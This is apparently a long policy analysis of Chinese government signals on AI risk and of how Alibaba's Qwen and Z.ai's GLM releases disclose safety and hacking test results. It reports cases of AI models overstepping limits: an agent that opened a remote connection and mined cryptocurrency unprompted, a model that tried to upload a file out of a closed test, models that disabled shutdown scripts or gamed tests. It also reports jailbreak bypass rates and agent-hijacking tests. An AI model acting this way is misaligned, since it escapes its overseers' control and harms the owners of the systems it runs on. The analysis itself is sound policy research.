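The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". When another official repeated this well-known slogan in an essay that year, Concordia AI took it as a hint of concern about loss of control in *AI Safety in China #20*. The hint is weak, since officials use the slogan for technology in general. In July 2025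 Premier Li Qiang gave a warning no more detailed than Xi's, saying that AI development must be weighed against its security risks, as Bailey and Lin (2025) reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

In January 2026 Xi spoke of technology escaping control at another Politburo study session. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that he was discussing future technologies as a whole. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, so a developer would have had only a few sentences to interpret.

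In May the CAC and other bodies issued much more specific guidelines for AI agents. Under them, developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. They cover product engineering and, as reported, do not call for public disclosure of that work.

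### Xi's speech and the warnings that followed

On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time, as Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch for both intrinsic and derivative risks. The frameworks use "intrinsic" for risks that come from the technology itself, such as a model whose decisions nobody can explain, and "derivative" for its wider effects, such as lost jobs. Xi also used the term "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and he made it in public rather than in a closed Politburo meeting.

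Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders had usually left it to the end of their remarks on AI or mentioned it only briefly. Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response, and Schaefer thought the most likely early effects were more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. But Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open source, so developers had no instruction to stop publishing weights. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 only four weeks after the speech, which is too soon to attribute the delay to the speech under the three-month rule.

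Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI and national security. He called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He was particularly worried about American models, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. TC260 released its third framework on 14 September.

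The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, where Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same post records some doubts. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

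The essay's remedies are also milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan wanted governments to share tools for tracing vulnerabilities and assessing risk, to draw safety red lines and to keep AI under human control. Because countries distrust one another, Qing Yuan recommended starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay contains no call to slow AI development and no instructions for companies about testing or publishing.

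### What officials mean by control

"Controllable" (可控) has long been a term in Chinese technology policy. Arcesati explains that it may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic over foreign suppliers. So when Xi says AI must stay under human control, he may mean that no model should ever resist its operators, or that the Party should stay in charge of a technology that could weaken it.

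Those who think the official concern about catastrophe is real can point to the growing detail of official texts, as Sheehan and Singer did with the 2025 framework. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the framework's principle on control was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and mentioned a scenario of "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. Chinese and foreign experts also launched a report on risks to "even human survival" at a 2025 CAC conference, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Arcesati herself thinks Xi's mention of intrinsic risks might show a worry about flaws in how models work.

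She doubts, though, that China's leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, defined human control broadly enough to include people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Chen's essay is even easier to read as political. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the six main risks he listed was to the security of China's political regime. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises the ministry's fear that cheap, persuasive machine-written text could undermine the Party's leadership. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society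 apart.

Sheehan's account falls between these views. When he asked people involved in the 2025 framework about its passages on misuse and control, he learned that the issues were on the agenda but officials had not yet formed a view on them. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he adds that Americans tend to fit each new event into a story about human-level AI approaching, while China's political leaders do not.

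Both readings can also be right. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the 2025 framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival together. By autumn 2026, TC260 was describing models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, which made it hard to argue that the concern was only political. The minister of state security used the most political language, while the CAC and TC260, whose rules and standards developers have to follow, used the most technical.

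How a developer understood "control" would affect what it published. A company that understood it politically would tighten its content filters, and might report the result as a step 1 score. One that understood it as independence from foreign suppliers might buy Chinese chips, which would not appear in a safety table. Only a company that took loss of control literally would have a reason to test whether its model copies itself or deceives its testers.

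### How directly each signal spoke to developers

The table lists the signals from most to least direct, based on how clearly a developer could tell from each one what to do. If they were ordered by political weight, Xi's speech would come first.

| Rank | Signal | Main audience | What it asked of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | The companies that signed | Red-team models and be open about their abilities and risks |
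| 2 | Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers of agents | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| 3 | The three governance frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Developers, service providers and users | Test for safety, with no duty to publish results |
| 4 | Xi's speech, July 2026 | Chinese officials and foreign governments | Nothing specific, but expect new laws |
| 5 | Third Plenum and Politburo sessions, 2024 to 2026 | Party and state officials | Nothing specific |
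| 6 | Chen's essay, September 2026 | Security officials | Nothing specific |
| 7 | *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Party members and foreign governments | Nothing specific |
| 8 | Ding at Davos and the launch of CnAISDA, early 2025 | Foreign governments and institutes | Nothing |

The regulator's warnings of early September fit between the third and fourth rows, because the CAC supervises the companies directly.

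Companies respond to official signals as well as instructions. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, attended the Shanghai conference and described officials' careful language there as guidance that companies interpret and may gain by following. A founder who heard Xi mention loss of control might have ordered a test for it the same week, without waiting for a rule. But Lu explains the speech itself by the progress of Chinese models, saying Beijing treated the safety of general models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged and took it up as they approached the frontier. In that case, stronger models could have prompted both the speech and the tests.

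Under the three-month rule, the commitments could have influenced documents published from 24 March 2025 onwards, and Xi's speech only those published from 17 October 2026. The September warnings, the third framework and the *Qiushi* essay, which was less than three weeks old on 6 December, all came too late to have influenced anything published by that date.

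## Alibaba's Qwen reports

Alibaba published safety results for Qwen2 in July 2024, two months before Beijing's first official signal of concern. Its next two technical reports included no safety results, although it had signed a pledge to be open about its models' risks before the second came out. Frontier risks became prominent only at the launch of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, and press accounts of it give Alibaba's conclusions but not the scores behind them.

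### Qwen2: results before the first signal

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has a short section on safety. Alibaba's Qwen team collected prompts likely to get round a model's refusals, tried them on three models in several languages, and measured the share that drew a harmful answer. Across the four categories tested, the largest Qwen2 chat model gave harmful answers to none of the prompts on illegal behaviour, 2.4% of those on fraud, 2.5% of those on privacy and 22.9% of those on pornography. The team wrote that even people find pornography hard to classify.

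Because the team used jailbreak prompts, the report reaches step 2 of the disclosure scale. The results also served as a selling point, since the other two models were competitors. Qwen2 did much better than Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral that gave harmful answers to 15% of the privacy prompts. Qwen2's lead over OpenAI's GPT-4 was never more than one percentage point. The section doesn't give the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell whether that lead was due to chance.

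None of the four topics is a frontier risk. Even if some of the prompts on illegal behaviour concerned hacking or weapons, the results are refusal rates, which don't measure dangerous capabilities.

### Two reports without safety tests

The Qwen2.5 models came out too early to have been influenced by TC260's first framework, but their technical report of 19 December 2024 came just late enough that it could have been. The report contains no safety test of the finished models. The team listed harmlessness among the qualities it wanted from its reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training, and tested how well that model ranked safe answers above harmful ones. Those results don't measure the safety of Qwen2.5's own answers, so the report is at step 0.

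The Qwen3 report of 14 May 2025 is a better test of whether the signals had any effect, because it was the first main Qwen report that the AI Safety Commitments could have influenced under the three-month rule. Alibaba had signed them almost five months earlier. This report also has no safety tests, and is at step 0. It has a heading for "alignment", which AI safety researchers use to mean making a model's goals match what people intend, but the Qwen team used the word for tests of how well the model follows instructions and writes.

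By then, Alibaba had almost certainly run the content-security tests that its public chatbot needed, so it could have published the results in both reports. Qwen3 was also much better at programming than Qwen2, yet its 2025 report, which includes many coding scores, has no hacking test.

### Qwen3Guard and its harm categories

In autumn 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that check text for harmful content. Chatbot operators can use them to screen prompts, answers or both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) came out in October, a month after Framework 2.0, which was too soon for the framework to have shaped the report's harm categories. Those categories still show what Alibaba thought a safety filter should catch at the time.

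| Qwen3Guard category | What it covers | Nearest frontier risk in Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Depictions of violence and instructions for it, including how to make or obtain weapons | Weapons, though with no separate treatment of chemical, biological or nuclear ones |
| Non-violent illegal acts | Advice on crimes such as hacking, theft and making drugs | Cyberattack, as one crime among several |
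| Sexual content | Sexual descriptions and images | None |
| Personal information | Disclosure of private details such as addresses | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement or methods | None |
| Unethical acts | Discrimination, hate speech, harassment and similar material | None |
| Politically sensitive topics | False information about governments, historical events or public figures | Large-scale manipulation, loosely |
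| Copyright violation | Unauthorised use of protected work | None |
| Jailbreaks (prompts only) | Attempts to override a model's instructions | None |

The list is much closer to the content rules than to the framework's passages on extreme risk. Discrimination and copyright infringement, for example, are among the 31 risks in TC260's 2024 requirements. A request for a nerve agent recipe would count as violence, as would a request for a bloody fight scene. Grouping them may be enough for a filter that only has to block both, but a developer would learn little from the combined figure about how well a model could help a poisoner.

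Qwen3Guard does not cover loss of control and could hardly detect it, because the filter checks only prompts and answers. If an agent copied its own files to another server while sending its user a harmless-looking progress report, the filter would mark the report as safe.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes how the Qwen3Guard filter works. The filter comes in three sizes and two versions, one that judges a whole prompt or answer and one that judges an answer word by word as the chatbot writes it. Both label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. People with different standards can use the same filter, because a strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode treats it as safe.

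The filter's scores depend heavily on the mode. The Qwen team scored it from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. On one benchmark the middle-sized version scored 91.6 in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode, and on another it scored 84.8 and 40.5. The team reported that the filter ranked first on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks, but the reported averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A company has to pick a mode before it knows what its users will type, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

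These figures measure how well Qwen3Guard recognises harmful text, not how often Qwen3 produces it, so the filter's report can't raise the Qwen3 report's rating. The team did use the filter to retrain Qwen3-4B, a small model, and published the share of safe answers it gave to jailbreak prompts before and after retraining. That result reaches step 2, but for an experimental model rather than the flagship.

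### Alibaba's other safety papers

Alibaba continued this work in 2026 with YuFeng-XGuard, another filter built on Qwen3. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 such filters, found that YuFeng-XGuard was one of three that explained their judgements and one of four that could sort prompts into risk categories chosen by the user. A company worried about biological weapons could therefore add a category for them. This makes YuFeng-XGuard more flexible than Qwen3Guard, but a paper about it is evidence only about a filter.

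*Let It Flow*, a paper from an Alibaba team at the end of 2025, comes much closer to loss of control. It describes ROME, an agent built on a Qwen3 model. During training, ROME opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and the team found out through firewall alerts. Nine months later, TC260 listed this kind of unauthorised use of resources among the risks of AI models in version 3.0 of its framework.

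The ROME paper is an unusually candid disclosure about ROME, but not about the Qwen models that Alibaba sells, because the team didn't test whether they would do the same. It does show that people at Alibaba had seen such behaviour themselves and could publish an account of it, so lack of awareness is a poor explanation for any silence on the subject in Alibaba's later model documents.

### Launch posts in place of technical reports

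Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025, about a week after Framework 2.0. It was the company's largest model at the time, with more than a trillion parameters, according to The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025). The main document was a launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* (2025). Alibaba Cloud asks researchers to cite the post itself and refers them to the older Qwen3 report for background. The post describes what the model can do and how to connect to it but gives no safety results, which leaves it at step 0.

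The Qwen3.5 generation followed in early 2026. According to the bibliography of *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model card for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, cites another launch post as the official source. Alibaba still published a full paper on a related model in April, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). But a launch post is partly an advertisement, so a company has less reason to include awkward results in one than in a research paper.

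### Qwen4-Max: frontier risk without figures

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. This was the first launch of a Qwen flagship at which Alibaba is known to have emphasised frontier risk. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the company removed training data that could strengthen the model's attack skills but kept data on finding and repairing software flaws. The company also added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

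Alibaba's internal experts concluded that the model was substantially better at cyberdefence and that protection against offensive use was significantly stronger, Jornal Económico reported in *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026). These claims are hard to judge together without scores for both defensive and offensive skills. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so a model that has become better at defence may also have become more useful to attackers.

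Alibaba went further in its statements to the press. According to the Emirati news site 24 (2026), the company said its internal tests had found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters*, citing Reuters, gives a slightly different version, in which the tests found no evidence that the model could greatly expand users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Neither account gives the number of tasks, the success rate or the threshold at which a result would have counted as dangerous.

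The only safety figure in the coverage comes from a test of secure coding, which checks whether the code a model writes is safe to use. Alibaba told Reuters that Qwen4-Max had scored 14.7% on the test, up from 8% for the previous model. If someone asks for a login page, for instance, the model should not write one that lets strangers in. Le Monde Informatique's *Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d'IA axé sur la performance* (2026) lists the flaws that Alibaba tried to reduce during training, including code injection and weak access controls. A better score means safer products for customers, but the test doesn't measure whether the model could break into other people's systems.

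The coverage also mentions no test for loss of control, although Alibaba had a recent reason to run one. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Stan says the new safeguards followed this scrutiny. Cohere's report may have affected how Alibaba presented the launch, but it probably came too late to have prompted the filtering, because developers choose training data long before release.

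The timing of the official signals fits somewhat better. Xi's speech came four months before the launch, early enough to have had an influence under the three-month rule but not under a six-month rule. Version 3.0 of the framework came only two months and two days before the launch, too late under either rule.

Whether Qwen4-Max reaches step 3 depends on what counts as a result. Alibaba reported a conclusion about dangerous capabilities, which it had not done for Qwen3 or Qwen3-Max. But "our tests found nothing significant" gives readers no more to check than the fictional Lotus company's statement that its model was suitable for release. The stricter rating of 0 seems right, although it gives Qwen4-Max the same rating as launches where Alibaba did not discuss misuse at all.

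### The direction of change

| Release and document | Date of document | Latest earlier signal | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 technical report | July 2024 | None | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 technical report | December 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | 0 |
| Qwen3 technical report | May 2025 | Politburo session, April 2025 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Max launch post | September 2025 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | 0 |
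| Qwen3Guard technical report | October 2025 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Not applicable to the Qwen3 flagship |
| Qwen3.5 launch post and Qwen3.5-Omni report | Early 2026 | Politburo session, January 2026 | Not rated |
| Qwen4-Max launch statements | November 2026 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | 0, or 3 if a verdict without figures counts |

The documentation of Qwen's main models scored lower on the strict rating after the first signal and had not recovered by November 2026. The score may have risen briefly in early 2026, but the Qwen3.5 documents that would show this are unrated. In 2024 Alibaba published figures on fraud and pornography, whereas in 2026 it described precautions against cyberattack and weapons without publishing figures. The 2026 material is closer to official concerns about frontier risk, but outsiders can check less of it.

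### Closed weights and disclosure

Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed before Qwen4-Max, although Stan contrasts that model's closed weights with earlier Qwen flagships. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the company's top models had been closed since late 2025. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba unveiled on 2 August 2026. The company published its weights within a week, making it the first downloadable Max model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Three months later, Alibaba kept the next Max model's weights closed.

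Alibaba did not consistently disclose more or less about safety for closed models than for open ones. It published safety results for Qwen2 but not for Qwen3, both of which had open weights. It also published none for the closed Qwen3-Max, but gave the fullest account of frontier-risk precautions for Qwen4-Max, which was also closed.

There is also no evidence that Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed because of a test result. None of the accounts of the launch links the two, and the company had been closing its largest models for a year before it began to describe such precautions. Selling access to a model that competitors can't download is a sufficient commercial reason. Qwen4-Max would have reached step 4 if Alibaba had tied its release decision to a test result.

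Alibaba also plans to release smaller Qwen4 models with open weights, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), though Radar Digital reports that the company has set no date. If Alibaba trains them on the same filtered data, outsiders will be able to test for themselves how much hacking skill remains. They could also retrain the models on the kind of material Alibaba removed and measure how quickly the skill returns.

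## Z.ai's GLM reports and the delayed GLM-5.3 weights

Z.ai went further than Alibaba by publicly tying a release decision to a model's hacking skill. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its earlier model documents had shown little sign of such caution.

### From GLM-4 to GLM-5.2

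The company, then called Zhipu, included a safety test in its GLM-4 technical report of June 2024, three months before Beijing's first signal. The test, SafetyBench, is a set of multiple-choice questions from researchers at Tsinghua University. It covers seven categories: offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. A question might describe a child who has drunk cleaning fluid and ask which of several responses is safest. GLM-4 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and slightly worse than GPT-4.

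The GLM-4.5 report of August 2025 used the same benchmark. The model averaged about 90 out of 100 and scored lowest in the unfairness and bias category. More than seven months earlier, the company had signed the AI Safety Commitments, which promised red-teaming for severe threats, but its published safety test was still the one from 2024.

Both reports are at step 1 of the disclosure scale. SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick out the safe answer, but a model that can do so may still write a harmful answer when a user asks for it. Only its questions on illegal activities come close to addressing a frontier risk, and they don't measure dangerous capabilities.

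GLM-4.6 followed at the end of September 2025 with a launch post and a model card but no technical report of its own. The benchmarks covered reasoning, programming and agent tasks. The release included no safety results, so it is at step 0.

A hacking test, CyberGym, appeared in the model card *GLM-5* in February 2026. It requires a model to find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors, and Z.ai ran all 1,507 tasks. The card lists CyberGym among tests of programming and tool use, as a measure of capability, so the card stays at step 0. Z.ai also asks researchers to cite the technical report *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) for GLM-5.3, but a paper from February can't contain safety tests of a model finished in August.

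Z.ai published less about hacking for GLM-5.2, which it released on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared its own tests with Z.ai's figures and found that Z.ai had reported no results for hacking skill, safeguards or the security of agents. That leaves GLM-5.2 at step 0 too. Two months later Z.ai did publish a CyberGym score of 77.2% for GLM-5.2, but only as a comparison in the model card for its successor. Either Z.ai had the score in June and left it out, or it had not yet run the test.

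### What outside testers found in GLM-5.2

Government and private testers filled much of this gap within weeks. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. More powerful exploits earn more points, from those that cause a crash to those that run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users.

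Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate using a different method. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model may stall for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

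The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 was weakest at long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model wrote custom exploits and changed its approach when a first attempt failed, but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then lost track of the task. In June 2026, then, GLM-5.2 could help a skilled attacker with difficult individual steps but could not reliably run a whole operation alone.

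The findings on refusals depend on how testers worded their requests. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without stating a malicious aim. The model might therefore refuse to help attack a hospital but would help someone who asked only for an exploit for the hospital's browser. The non-profit SaferAI reported no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That fits CAISI's results if SaferAI's tasks also stated no malicious aim.

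CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its result is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of its usefulness to someone making a pathogen. GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded.

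Together, CAISI, AISI and Irregular published the kinds of results that would have put a Z.ai document at step 2 or 3. CAISI and Irregular ran the model on computers they controlled, which was possible because the weights were open. This is an advantage of open weights, but outsiders who rely on it learn about a danger only after the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### The GLM-5.3 scores

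GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai improved it through further training. Z.ai published three hacking scores when it announced GLM-5.3. The table compares them with the scores of GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5, the later version of Anthropic's restricted model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
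| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in V8 into exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Complete attack-development tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym is less than one percentage point from a single run, so it means little. Its gains in exploitation are much larger. It more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score and completed over three times as many ExploitGym tasks, although it completed only 15% of them even with six hours. A working exploit brings an attacker much closer to a break-in than finding a flaw does. Z.ai's figures also look credible, because the ExploitBench score it reported for GLM-5.2 is only three points above the one CAISI had measured a month earlier.

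Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking skill as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. That is only partly right, because Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Z.ai meant the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities but had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them.

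### The two-week delay

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. The company described three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It wanted these safeguards to stop attacks without blocking people who were fixing bugs, teaching security or testing systems with permission. A "trusted access" programme would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users.

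Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety to justify delaying the release of open weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open release. Another company may have delayed a model for the same reason without announcing it.

Critics objected that the safeguards would be harder to enforce once people could download the model, alter it or connect it to other tools. Request screening, monitoring and identity checks run on Z.ai's servers, so the published weights would not include them. Only the refusal training would remain in a downloaded copy, and AISI warns that users can often reverse it easily. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model.

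The delay could still have done some good. During those two weeks, selected security partners had access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It argued that the weights should be released afterwards because small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong tools as much as the large companies with access to Mythos do. Z.ai could point to Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells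 a closed competitor, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

It is less clear who tested the model during the delay. *The Batch* mentions vetted security partners without naming any. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names testers, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, but their tests took place before the announcement. The tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, which shows how useful the model was for finding software flaws, not how well its safeguards resisted misuse. Some of the same organisations may have continued testing after 14 August, though no account of the launch says so.

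The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, writes that Z.ai had let its announced date pass, but 28 August was exactly two weeks after the announcement. He also notes that Z.ai did not release the model under the very permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. Licence terms are unlikely to deter criminals, though they may deter companies with lawyers.

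Z.ai did not publish the assessment results in the model card. The card has no safety section and doesn't mention the delay, the partners or any change to the safeguards. A single pair of figures, such as the share of malicious requests the model refused on 14 August and on 28 August, would have shown whether the two weeks made any difference. Results may exist in another document, but people downloading the model would expect to find them in the card.

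Z.ai also gave a release date before the assessment was complete, and the accounts of the announcement mention no result that would have led it to keep the weights closed. A stated limit of the kind Z.ai had promised in Seoul, such as a maximum ExploitBench score, would have let outsiders judge whether GLM-5.3 passed. Without one, it is unclear whether the assessment was a test the model could have failed or a fixed period for improvements before a release Z.ai had already decided on.

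While the weights of GLM-5.3 were still unavailable, Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under an MIT licence. Flash may have been much weaker at hacking, which would justify the different treatment, but *The Batch* gives no hacking scores for it.

### Tests after the release

Outside testers soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Z.ai had reported. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Multi-stage attacks had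 been the main weakness of GLM-5.2, which failed every such scenario it attempted for Irregular only months earlier.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended restricting such models, so their description of the safeguards as "lax" comes from an interested party. Even so, a bypass rate of at least 64% is hard to reconcile with the idea that two weeks of strengthening had made the model safe to release, and Z.ai's model card contains no figure that contradicts this rate.

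### Documentation or release practice

Z.ai changed both its documentation and its release practice in August 2026, but the change in release practice was larger.

| Document | Date | Safety or hacking results | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 technical report | June 2024 | SafetyBench | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 technical report | August 2025 | SafetyBench | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 launch post and model card | September 2025 | None | 0 |
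| GLM-5 model card | February 2026 | CyberGym, as a measure of skill | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 launch documents | June 2026 | None | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 announcement | 14 August 2026 | Three hacking tests, given with the reason for the delay | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 model card | 28 August 2026 | The same tests, with no mention of the delay | 0, or 3 on a generous reading |

The announcement reaches step 4 because Z.ai published hacking scores, treated hacking ability as a danger and postponed the weights as a result. That rating applies only to the decision to delay. Z.ai decided two weeks later to go ahead with the release, and nobody outside the company can tell which test result, if any, led to that decision.

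The model card is harder to rate. Its remark that hacking skill grew faster than expected could be a warning, and Cornelißen calls the card remarkably open on the subject. But the next sentence presents the model as the state of the art in finding vulnerabilities, and the hacking scores appear in the same table as those for programming and office work. On the strict reading, the card treats hacking as a selling point. Someone reading it on Hugging Face in September would not have learned that Z.ai had thought GLM-5.3 too risky to publish a month before.

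Z.ai had moved from releasing GLM-5.2 with no hacking results to releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, with limited access first. Xi's speech was too recent to count as a cause. The frameworks and the AI Safety Commitments could have played a part, but they were already in place in June, when Z.ai published nothing about hacking. Baptista and Chen noticed that the language of the announcement resembled Anthropic's description of its own limited release of Mythos, which suggests that Z.ai was at least watching its American competitor.

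### The risks that remain undocumented

Z.ai published results for only one frontier risk, cyberattack, with GLM-5.3. The model card contains no test for help with chemical or biological weapons, although CAISI had reported in July that GLM-5.2 answered many sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so it probably retains most of GLM-5.2's biology knowledge. The card doesn't cover large-scale manipulation either. Z.ai has given the Future of Life Institute some general information about its safety work, but that can't replace testing a particular model.

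The card also omits loss of control, although Z.ai had seen models misbehave. Its notes describe precautions against cheating in several tests. For the hacking tests, Z.ai blocked most of the internet so that the model couldn't look up answers. In one programming test, it used automatic checks to catch what it called "malicious behaviors", such as unauthorised downloads. It also studied how the model gained rewards during training without doing the task. Z.ai took these steps to keep its scores and training reliable, and the card doesn't say how often the model tried to cheat.

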